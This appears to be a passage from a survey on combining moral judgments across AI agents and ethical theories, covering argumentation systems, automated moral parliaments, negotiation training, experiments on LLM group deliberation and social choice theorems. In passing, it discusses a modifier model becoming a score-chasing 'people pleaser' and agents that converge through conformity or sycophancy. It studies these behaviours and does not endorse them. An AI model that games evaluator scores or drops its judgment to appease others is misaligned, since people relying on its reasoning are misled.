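| Report | User | Report the threat | none |
| Business | Manufacturer | The manufacturer does business in Norway | none |
| Collect | Manufacturer | Collect data without permission | Law, Privacy, GDPR |
| GDPR | Manufacturer and law | Comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Collect |

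The procedure has four levels, and the system moves to the next one if a dilemma remains.

1. *Consider each stakeholder separately.* The law's argument is Law and the manufacturer's obligation is Collect. The user has two arguments, but Privacy defeats Report. The three stakeholders therefore want the speaker to comply with the law, collect data and protect privacy, and each pair of demands conflicts.
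2. *Put all the arguments together.* Two sets can now stand, Privacy with Business, and Collect with Report and Business. Law is in neither, because Collect defeats it and only Privacy could defeat Collect in return, but Privacy and Law exclude each other. Report is back because Collect defeats Privacy, which had been blocking it.
3. *Combine the norms themselves.* The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about businesses together produce the GDPR argument, which neither stakeholder could make alone. It defeats Collect, which lets Law back in. There are now three sets that can stand, so the conflict has become worse.
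4. *Rank the stakeholders.* Jiminy has norms of its own for this. The law takes priority over the manufacturer if a device collects data, and over the user if there is a grave threat. Only one set survives, and the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

Combining norms can also settle a dilemma. In a variation, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission for businesses not to protect privacy. Because permissions take priority over obligations, the new argument removes the user's objection, and in their construction it also defeats Collect. Only one set remains, in which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat, so nobody has to rank the stakeholders.

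Unlike in a poll, one argument can prevail against several here, and the system can explain its decision by listing which arguments defeated which. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a later discussion of the design, also counts this as an advantage. But the decision depends heavily on choices the designers make beforehand, including the single list of conflicting conclusions that all stakeholders share. On the list in this example, complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, but complying with the GDPR, a privacy law, does not. A different list could produce a different decision from the same norms.

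The speaker's decision is also an odd sort of agreement. It reports the threat because of a norm that came from the user, even though the user's norms alone would put privacy first. The dilemma ends only because Jiminy ranks the stakeholders, which raises the question of who chose the ranking, as with the weights in a vote. In the earlier smart home design, Liao and colleagues ranked values instead, with legality at the top. One way of comparing sets of values favoured calling the police about the teenager, while another left a tie. They suggested that users could set the ranking for a device that can't do much harm, and expected certification authorities to supply rankings as such systems develop.

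There are practical limits too. Stakeholders have to foresee the situations their norms will cover. The number of candidate sets grows exponentially from level to level, so Liao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could use the best recommendation it has reached when time runs out.

### Delegates that amend proposals

Jiminy chooses among conclusions already written into its norms. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a system that can also write new options. This system, the Automated Moral Parliament, adapts Newberry and Ord's imagined parliament, with AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes a proposal, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' proposals, and an evaluator that scores from 0 to 1 how well a proposal fits the delegate's theory.

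In their example, twenty people are stranded on a desert island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian amends this to shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, with everyone's basic needs met. The virtue ethicist repairs a weakness in that amendment by adding that people must not lie about their needs. None of the delegates started with the final proposal.

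The other two proposals go through the same process. The evaluators then score all three final versions, and the version with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The parliament therefore ends by calculating expected choiceworthiness, which still requires the three theories' scores to be comparable.

A modifier that learned only to raise the total score would become what Ouwerx and colleagues call a "people pleaser". To prevent this, they would give the modifier a bonus for a winning proposal only if its own evaluator scores the proposal above a threshold. They also see a problem with how delegates amend proposals, since a deontologist who can only add text can't do much with "Pull the lever, sacrificing one life to save five", but delegates who can delete text might throw away every proposal they dislike and start again.

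Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. Three chatbots saw 40 answers to moral questions, with human scores for each theory, and then scored 20 new answers. Compared with the same chatbots giving one overall score per answer, separate scores reduced the squared error by 35% for Claude, 72% for Bard and 64% for ChatGPT. The reduction was close to inevitable, because the chatbots that gave one score had seen no examples and a single number can't match three different targets. For instance, one of the example answers, that promises should always be kept, scores 1 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The researchers left the more interesting question, whether language models can improve each other's moral proposals, for later work.

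Yaacov's framework makes deliberation more open-ended. The system would map the considerations in a case, expand the map, explore possible resolutions, and only then weigh the remaining reasons. A universal layer would learn moral limits from ethical theories and from cases where following a theory leads to an indefensible result. Within those limits, a local layer would add the norms of a culture or institution and learn how to weigh competing considerations.

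A system that deliberates could also question its task. In Yaacov's example, researchers want to launch a weather balloon to collect valuable data, but a launch from any of the sites would destroy a village's only source of clean water. The system might decide against launching, whereas one that only scores launch sites will pick the least bad site.

Yaacov proposes a design but reports no experiment, and one part of the design seems to undermine his argument. Deliberation is slow, so he would train a faster model on the system's conclusions and use it for urgent decisions. That model would learn from past cases but could not examine a new one as deeply, which is much the same weakness he finds in Dognin and colleagues' weights.

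### Training models to negotiate

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the process of reaching agreement directly. They used a language model to write 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether the last ventilator should go to a young parent or to an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. They also prepared 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as a cost minimiser and a quality maximiser, or a strict follower of protocol and an improviser.

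Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model take opposing personas and discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, one copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they never agree, the score is zero. The model produces eight dialogues for each dilemma, and training makes the responses in the higher-scoring dialogues more likely.

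The researchers compared the negotiating model with one trained for the same objective without negotiation. The negotiating model did about as well on Collective Agency, was substantially better at resolving conflicts, and kept its general abilities. The conflict test used 100 new dilemmas with new personas, and a different language model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. So it seems that a fairly small model can learn to negotiate.

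It is less clear that moral agents should learn it this way. A dialogue without agreement always scores zero, so a poor compromise scores at least as well as a justified refusal. The score also depends on the final text, with no separate check that either persona's concern survived. Both copies are instructed to increase Collective Agency, so they share a goal from the start, unlike the clinic's outcome and duty agents. If the duty agent believes that telling the partner is forbidden, this training would push it to agree to a compromise anyway.

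### What happens when language models discuss

On the Moral Integrity Corpus, a debate among five value-specific agents scored barely higher than the best single agent. The scores measured the wording of the final answer, so they provide little evidence about how the discussion affected the agents' judgments. Other experiments have examined that effect directly.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each agent rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The researchers ran every trial three times.

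In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups were more permissive than models answering alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group (an estimated effect of 0.594 in log-odds). Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, at about 5.2 times the odds. For GPT-4.1 it was about 1.8 times, and significant only in groups of three.

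Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the models, they found either less sensitivity to moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people.

The agents in each group were copies of one model and had no opposing moral views to reconcile, so the conversation itself changed their judgments. Part of the effect could come from extra time to think, which could be tested by having a single model reconsider its answer six times. But two of the six models already reason at length before answering, and their judgments shifted too. Discussion might therefore shift an ensemble's moral judgments in a direction that no designer chose. In the clinic, it could favour the outcome agent regardless of the credences.

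In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked whether a group's preferences can be predicted from its members' preferences. They had agents rate 90 statements about utilitarian ethics from 1 to 7. Six models from different companies answered alone, in groups of six copies of the same model, and in mixed groups with one copy of each. Each group discussed a statement for four rounds. The researchers repeated every question 12 times and collected more than 237,000 responses.

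For most of the models, a group of copies answered differently from the same model alone. Mixed groups' answers also differed from the average of their members' answers. Groups tended to move towards the ends of the scale, as if agents with mild opinions had strengthened one another's views.

Erisken and colleagues conclude that testing models individually doesn't reliably predict what a group of them will prefer. Their results rule out the simplest prediction, that a group's answer is the average of its members' answers. A rule that accounts for the group's regular shift towards the extremes might still work. The models were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers reversed both the statements and the answer scale, which should have left the scores unchanged, most models' scores for accepting harm shifted considerably.

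#### Losing facts

Deliberation should bring together facts that different agents hold. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested this on 710 personal conflicts from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed, and 1,044 public issues from news articles. They divided each case into single facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds.

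The table shows the share of important facts that still appeared in at least one agent's message, in groups where all agents could read each other's messages.

| Model | Ethics, round 1 | Ethics, round 2 | Ethics, round 3 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 60% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 85% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

In the worst case, when GPT-4.1 agents passed messages about the news along a chain, only 27% remained. The newer models lost far less, so the headline loss of up to 72% is not typical. The agents' positions also converged, and they ended up much less divided than people discussing issues online.

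An agent, like a person in a long conversation, can take a fact into account without repeating it, so some of the missing facts may still have influenced the result. But Wan and colleagues also found that the loss harmed moral judgment, and that the remaining facts could give a misleading picture of the case. If the clinic's agents stop mentioning the consent form after the first round, a final summary of their discussion may leave it out.

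#### Using a different model for each view

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tried to stop agents from agreeing too easily. In his "AI Council", three agents each argue for one policy over three rounds. Seven evaluators read the whole debate, and each ranks the three policies by an assigned value, such as security or simplicity, without seeing the others' rankings. Sela ran 120 of these deliberations, 60 about child welfare and 60 about housing. In 25 of the runs on each topic, every agent used the same small model. In the other 35, each evaluator used a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

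He measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, on a scale from 0% (an even split) to 100% (unanimity). Using several models instead of one reduced concentration from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing. The most popular child-welfare policy received an average of about 5.6 of the seven first choices with one model and about 4.5 with several. For housing, the average fell from about 4.5 to 3.4.

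Using several models instead of one changed the results more for housing than for child welfare. An intensive programme to keep families together won all 25 child-welfare runs with one model and 32 of 35 with several. Public housing won 23 of 25 housing runs with one model. With several, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties.

This is good evidence that a shared base model produces some of the agreement, which fits the strong similarities between models in other tests. It is weaker evidence that the remaining disagreement reflects the assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned security, but one reasoned consistently from it while another often drifted into arguments about performance. A different model can therefore add disagreement by following its instructions badly. Rotating the models among the values would help separate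 the effect of the model from the effect of the value. The single-model runs also all used the same model, and a different one might have agreed with itself less.

To correct for poor reasoning, Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasons fitted its value, then weighted the votes by those scores. Concentration fell further for child welfare, to 40.8%, but rose to 26.6% for housing, because the two values with the highest scores both tended to favour deregulation. A designer may therefore have to choose between giving more weight to faithful reasoning and preserving more disagreement. By his measure, both sides reasoned faithfully in only about half the pairs of values that should conflict.

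### Persuasion or conformity?

Agents that converge may have heard a good reason to change their minds or simply followed the others. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws this distinction for chatbots, and argues that users should be able to tell whether a system revised its view for reasons or to appease them. Losing disagreement is not always bad, and *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) objects only when developers suppress it without justification. Deliberation is meant to let agents change their views for good reasons, as when a duty agent changes its view because of the consent form.

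There is some evidence for each explanation. Sela cites Betz and colleagues, who found that models' opinions change in structured ways that look more like persuasion than blind agreement. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found a mixture of conformity and reluctance to change that varied by model. Erisken and colleagues identified peer pressure as a common reason for agents to shift. But they chose a prompt that would lead most groups to a single answer, so their agents may have converged partly because of the instructions.

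In Sela's failed experiments, many evaluators who saw one another's criticisms switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had supported. They had no majority to conform to, but they were hardly responding to good reasons either. A single relevant counterargument could make small models give way. When Sela asked them to check their own reasoning instead, none changed its vote in ten runs. These models either kept their position entirely or abandoned it, and Sela expects larger models to weigh arguments better.

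A third explanation, which fits more of the evidence, is that an assigned moral view may wear off during a conversation, leaving the agents with the opinions of their base model. Wan and colleagues found that final positions stayed close to the base models' initial leanings. This would also explain why mixing models helped in Sela's experiment, where evaluators couldn't see each other's votes and so had no majority to follow. It doesn't easily explain why copies of one model become more permissive in groups, since a model alone should already express its own leanings.

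Researchers could distinguish these explanations with fairly simple tests. In the clinic example, they could tell the duty agent only that the other two favour pressing the patient, and in a separate run show it only their reasons, without saying how many agents hold them. If the count alone changes its view, it is conforming. To check whether the quality of the reasons matters, they could replace the real reasons with irrelevant ones in the same confident tone. They could also tell the agent afterwards that the consent form contains no exception. An agent that changed its mind because of the form should then change it back.

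Researchers could test whether agents return to the base model's view by first asking the model about the case without assigning it a moral view. They would then set up a discussion in which the majority and the better arguments both favour a different option. If the agents still returned to the model's original answer, neither persuasion nor conformity would explain the shift. Keshmirian and colleagues asked each agent for a private judgment after the discussion, but this is a weaker test because the agent was reflecting on the same conversation that may have swayed it.

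### Reporting disagreement instead of removing it

If agreement among language models is a poor sign that they have settled a question, a system could report their disagreement instead. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers that does this. A language model or the user first lists people affected by a policy, and each agent combines one such person's background with a system of values. The agents then make proposals and object to them under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it targets, and it stands if nobody answers it. The system works out which proposals survive using the same theory of attacks between arguments as Jiminy.

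If the agents don't agree, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a result, along with the reasons behind each position. It can also produce several reports on the same debate, each judging the proposals by a different standard, such as an ethical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The rule about quoting should make it easier to see whether an agent changed its position in response to an argument. The rule about unanswered objections could cause a sound proposal to fail if the model defending it misses a reply that a stronger model would have made.

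Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe how the tool works but give no measurements of its quality. They warn that the agents carry the biases of their underlying models, and that a debate among them is not a consultation with the public. Their approach suits an advisory tool, since a minister can read about a disagreement and then decide. The clinic's assistant would still need a voting rule or a person to make the decision, because the partner remains at risk while the agents disagree.

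## What makes the combined decision coherent

The judgments of the clinic's assistant also have to fit together, whether it reaches them by voting, fusing answers or arguing. They are coherent within a case if its ranking of the options contains no cycles and the claims it accepts don't contradict one another. They are coherent across cases if two cases alike in every morally relevant way get the same verdict. They are coherent over time if the assistant doesn't reverse a decision when nothing relevant has changed. For example, if it gives a patient until Friday to tell the partner, it shouldn't tell the partner itself on Tuesday unless something relevant has changed.

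Consistency is a modest standard. An assistant that kept every confidence, even when someone's partner would die as a result, could meet it. But people who disagree about ethics can still agree that a system which contradicts itself has gone wrong. Single language models sometimes contradict themselves, as Nokhiz and colleagues found, and an ensemble can do so even if every agent in it is consistent.

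### Majorities that run in a circle

In the original clinic case, a majority prefers pressing the patient (P) to each of the other two options, telling the partner (T) and keeping the confidence (K). Suppose the duty agent decides that pressing a frightened patient is a form of manipulation and moves it to last place. The other two agents keep their rankings.

| Agent | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
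| Outcome | 0.40 | T, P, K |
| Duty | 0.35 | K, T, P |
| Care | 0.25 | P, K, T |

The outcome and duty agents prefer T to P, so T beats P by 0.75 to 0.25. P beats K by 0.65 to 0.35, and K beats T by 0.60 to 0.40. Whichever option the assistant chooses, a majority would prefer another. Each majority consists of a different pair of agents, so no single agent has circular preferences.

If the assistant compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Starting with T and P leads to K, starting with P and K leads to T, and starting with K and T leads to P. The order in which someone entered the options would therefore determine whether the partner finds out. An assistant that switched plans whenever a majority preferred a different one would keep switching forever, unless it reached T and acted on it, because telling the partner can't be undone.

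*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) discusses the same problem in training language models on people's preferences. One remedy it describes is a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random using probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. With three options in a circle, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.50 for T over P, 0.30 for P over K and 0.20 for K over T, so the lottery gives K a 50% chance, T 30% and P 20%. If one option beats all the others, it gets 100%. The lottery makes the decision coherent within a case without breaking the circle at an arbitrary point, but decisions may be incoherent across cases because two identical patients may get different treatment.

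### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Agents can also vote on the reasons for a decision. Here the three clinic agents vote on two premises and a conclusion.

| Agent | The harm is serious | Serious harm justifies telling | Tell the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty | Yes | No | No |
| Care | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's row makes sense on its own. The duty agent thinks the harm is serious but doesn't think it justifies breaking a promise. The care agent thinks serious harm would justify telling, but considers this infection mild. The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is closely related to a problem legal scholars found in courts with several judges. The clinic's weights don't remove the dilemma, because any two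 agents outweigh the third.

A system could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion. The assistant would then tell the partner, although agents with 60% of the weight oppose doing so. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would stay silent but have no explanation for its silence that a majority of its agents accepts. The contradiction would also be easy to miss if the votes took place months apart. For example, the assistant might adopt a general policy on serious harm in January, classify this infection as serious in March, and vote on a particular patient in June.

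### Three impossibility theorems

Better voting rules can't remove all such problems. Three theorems show that some combinations of reasonable conditions are impossible to satisfy, so a designer has to decide which condition to give up.

#### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. There are at least three options and a finite number of agents, at least two. All the rankings, including the collective one, must be complete, so that they compare every pair of options, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. No rule meets all four of these conditions:

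- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every agent prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how the agents rank A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no agent whose preferences always prevail.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, much as philosophers of science have treated simplicity and other virtues as voters that rank scientific theories. The theorem would still apply, even if the principles had unequal weights, because its only limit on a voter's influence is that no voter can be a dictator.

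The table shows what happens in the circular clinic case when a designer gives up one of the requirements.

| Requirement dropped | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | Follow the most credible theory | T |
| Independence | Borda count | T |
| Independence | Instant runoff | K |
| Completeness | Rank A above B only if every agent does | None |
| A single definite ranking | Maximal lottery | K 50%, T 30%, P 20% |
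| Weak Pareto | Use a ranking that the designer wrote in advance | Whatever the designer wrote |
| Unrestricted domain | Use majority voting only if the options fit along a line | None |

Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is P, and the care agent's weight then goes to its second choice, K. As for the last row, the options in the original case can be arranged in the order K, P, T, from most to least protective of the secret, so that each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite. Majority preferences can't form a circle when every ranking has this shape. No arrangement works in the circular case, because a ranking with this shape can't put the middle option last, and each of the three options is last on some agent's list.

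Conitzer and colleagues conclude that avoiding dictators and vetoes generally requires weakening independence. A dictator is less objectionable among moral theories than among people, because a theory has no right to a share of power. But a system that follows only its favourite theory ignores outcomes that are catastrophic according to the others.

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but many moral agents return scores. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wrote in 1971, in a passage quoted in Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, that the impossibility arises because the theorem counts only the order of preferences. If all the theories share a scale, expected choiceworthiness meets the four conditions, adapted to scores, but it also becomes vulnerable to fanaticism.

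If the theories don't share a scale, the impossibility returns. Without a shared scale, multiplying an agent's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change the decision. These changes can turn any two scores, such as 100 for T and 60 for P, into any other two in the same order, such as 1 and 0. By independence, the comparison of T with P can depend only on each agent's scores for those two options. Only the order of the two scores can then affect the comparison, so the scores contain no more usable information than a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies.

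Normalization avoids this by using an agent's scores for other options to set the scale, which violates independence. This is why the absurd option of posting the patient's diagnosis online could change the winner from P to K. Another normalization method might be less sensitive to such options, but it can't meet all the conditions.

#### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved, without assuming independence, that no rule with an unrestricted domain can satisfy both weak Pareto and minimal liberalism and still always yield a best option from any set of options. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two agents each have the final say over at least one pair of options, meaning that the collective must prefer whichever option in the pair that agent prefers.

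The outcome and duty agents are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the duty agent decides between T and K, because that choice concerns the promise, and the outcome agent decides between P and K, because that choice concerns whether to protect the partner at all. With the rankings from the circular case, the duty agent puts K above T and the outcome agent puts P above K. Both prefer T to P, so weak Pareto requires T above P, and the combined ranking is circular.

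The decision depends on which condition the designer gives up. The assistant tells the partner if the duty agent loses its final say, and keeps the confidence if the outcome agent loses its final say. If the designer gives up weak Pareto, the assistant presses the patient, although both agents would rather tell the partner. The designer could instead restrict the domain by ruling out combinations of rankings that produce the conflict.

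Numerical scores don't remove the paradox, because a final say overrides them however large they are. The paradox matters less when the agents are moral theories, since a theory has no private life to protect. It matters more when agents represent people, or when a designer gives each specialist a veto in its own field. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants their own phone to block it. Deciding this by aggregating all users' views would violate that person's autonomy. In a hospital, a doctor may have a similar claim to decide because of their role.

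#### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved that the discursive dilemma is an instance of a more general problem. Suppose that at least two agents judge a set of propositions that includes two independent claims, a compound such as "if the first, then the second", and the negations of all of these. The clinic's premises and conclusion have this form. Each agent's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that they include everything on the list that follows from them. No rule can guarantee collective judgments with the same three properties while meeting all of these conditions:

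- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every combination of such judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which agent holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares this theorem with Arrow's. The two are related, but neither follows trivially from the other.

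Deducing the conclusion from votes on the premises violates systematicity. Accepting only what every agent accepts violates completeness, and in the clinic it would leave all three claims undecided. Copying one agent's judgments violates anonymity. Unequal weights also violate anonymity, so the 2002 theorem doesn't strictly apply to the clinic. But later versions replace anonymity with the weaker condition that no agent is a dictator, and the clinic's weighted vote produces an inconsistent result anyway.

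Another way to avoid the paradox is to restrict which combinations of judgments the agents may hold. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if the agents are unidimensionally aligned. They are aligned if they can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of equally weighted agents, the majority then always agrees with the agent in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The clinic's agents can't line up this way, because each is alone in its judgment on one of the three claims and would have to stand at one of the row's two ends.

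The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, so it doesn't affect a system that only adds up scores for options. Such a system avoids contradictory reasons because it produces no collective judgments about reasons. If agents instead give probabilities for the claims, and each agent's probabilities are consistent, their weighted average is also consistent. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the clinic's averages are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40, which are consistent as probabilities. The contradiction returns when the system accepts every claim above 0.5 and rejects every claim below it. A system that averages probabilities should therefore avoid converting each average separately into a verdict.

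### When the weights depend on the option

The rules so far use one set of credences for all the options in a case. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should depend on the context and may even need to differ between options. Time pressure counts against consequentialism, while novelty counts against a rule-based theory, as when an ambulance has to enter a park that bans vehicles.

In the formal model, each contextual factor assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pairing of a theory and an option. One of the two methods multiplies each theory's initial credence by these numbers, then rescales the results so that the theories' credences add up to 1 for each option. Expected choiceworthiness then uses a different set of credences for each option.

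In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade can deal with only one of two fires. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot considers two versions of utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, it judges each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows an established rule if there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. The rule here is to save lives where possible.

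The robot's predictions are unreliable because it has little computing power, so the contextual factor is 0.1 for every score that depends on them. The factor is 1 for the two-level theory's score for the right room, because that score comes from the rule.

| | Initial credence | Left: score | Left: adjusted credence | Right: score | Right: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
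| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes to the right one, which violates weak Pareto. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible whenever two conditions hold. First, the context can change the credences for each option into any other set of positive credences. Second, if some theory scores option A higher than some other theory scores option B, there are credences that make A win. Both of their methods of adjusting credences meet the first condition, and expected choiceworthiness meets the second.

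They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot example, the theories correspond to the departments and the rooms to the two sexes. The right room gets a better average because most of its weight falls on the theory that gives high scores.

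Szabo and Modgil don't consider the violation a fault. Their view has some merit, because both theories favor the left room based on the same poor, hurried prediction that the blockade will continue. The theories' agreement therefore provides little more support for that choice than one theory would alone.

But their method doesn't penalise the left room for that forecast. Both theories are unreliable there, so both credences shrink by the same factor, and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. The comparison with Berkeley also supports the opposite conclusion, because the departmental figures are the better guide to whether departments favoured men. By analogy, the robot should rely on the theories' shared preference rather than the combined score.

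The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the left room then gets 8.2 and the right room 3.9, so the robot goes left. With one set of credences for all options, adding a constant would never change the choice. A designer could keep context-dependent credences but use the same ones for every option in a given case, which restores weak Pareto. The system could then no longer treat a theory as reliable about one room and unreliable about the other. It would be better to represent that difference as uncertainty about the facts, by widening the range of consequences the robot considers for the left room.

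Learned aggregation can violate unanimity for a different reason. A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can rank answer B above answer A even if everyone prefers A. The model scores all answers with the same parameters, so values that fit most comparisons well may get a unanimous one wrong. The proofs don't show how often this happens. A designer who trains an aggregator, as Dognin and colleagues did, could test for this error with questions on which all the agents agree.

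### Do voting rules avoid moral choices?

Baum and Slavkovik argue that designers who can't agree on a moral theory don't escape moral decisions by leaving the matter to a vote. Someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh each person's view, and which aggregation rule to use. These choices affect the result and need a moral justification. They may also be harder to challenge than an explicit moral theory, because they are hidden inside a trained model or a vaguely defined procedure.

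Conitzer and colleagues give a good example in a paper that Baum and Slavkovik say they disagree with. In the example, 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count ranks C first and instant runoff ranks A first. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, and ranks B first. The votes are the same each time, so the choice of rule determines the winner.

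The paper by Conitzer and colleagues contains an answer to Baum and Slavkovik's, which came out a year later. Developers already combine conflicting judgments whenever they train a model on feedback from many people. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual views into collective decisions, lets them see which rule they are using and what its properties are. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. If the system averages the ratings, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to the 3 they want. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the first evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. A developer who knows this can choose a rule according to whether strategic ratings are a concern.

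Halpern and colleagues show that the standard way of learning a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least under idealised conditions. If developers first reduce the evaluators' judgments on each pair to a single majority label, the method instead ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which is a different voting rule. That step changes how the system treats evaluators in the minority, though developers might see it as only cleaning up noisy data.

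Social choice theory can help people identify such choices, but they still have to make them. For example, it proves that Arrow's conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. Technical fixes can also require judgment. The Borda count is sensitive to near-copies of an option, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many others close to them. Someone then has to define when two answers are close. "Tell the partner today" and "tell the partner next week" differ by only a word or two, but the delay could matter more than anything else in the case.

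The two positions are therefore mostly compatible. Baum and Slavkovik are right that voting doesn't replace moral judgment, but they don't propose to abandon voting, only to make its assumptions explicit and open to revision. Social choice theory is one of the better tools for that. It needs some adapting for moral agents because many of its standard conditions express fairness between people. Anonymity, for instance, protects citizens from having their votes count for less, but there is no comparable reason to give every ethical theory the same weight.

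### Leaving hard choices open

All of these rules try to produce a decision, but sometimes a system might do better to report that there is no clear answer. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) defines a hard choice as one between incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother.

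The usual way to recognise such a choice is the small improvement test. If fighting and staying were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But the student would probably still be torn if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the war. He could know exactly what would follow from each option and still not know how to weigh them, so his difficulty isn't just a lack of information.

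Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices because they are built to optimise. An agent that reduces everything to one weighted sum will always find that one option scores higher or that the scores are equal. Pareto optimisation instead keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This doesn't identify hard choices either, because it can keep options that are easy to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

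Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that each give slightly different, but permissible, weights to the same objectives. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the choice is hard. The table applies this to the clinic with invented scores for protecting the partner and preserving the patient's trust.

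| Option | Protection | Trust | Total with weights 50:50 | Total with weights 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the partner | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Press the patient | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Press the patient, slightly improved | 6.2 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.52 |

The first model ranks pressing the patient above telling the partner, and the second ranks them the other way round. Both rank the improved version of pressing the patient above the original, but only the first ranks it above telling the partner, so the choice passes the test for being hard. If pressing the patient scored 8 for protection, both models would rank it above telling the partner and the choice would be easy.

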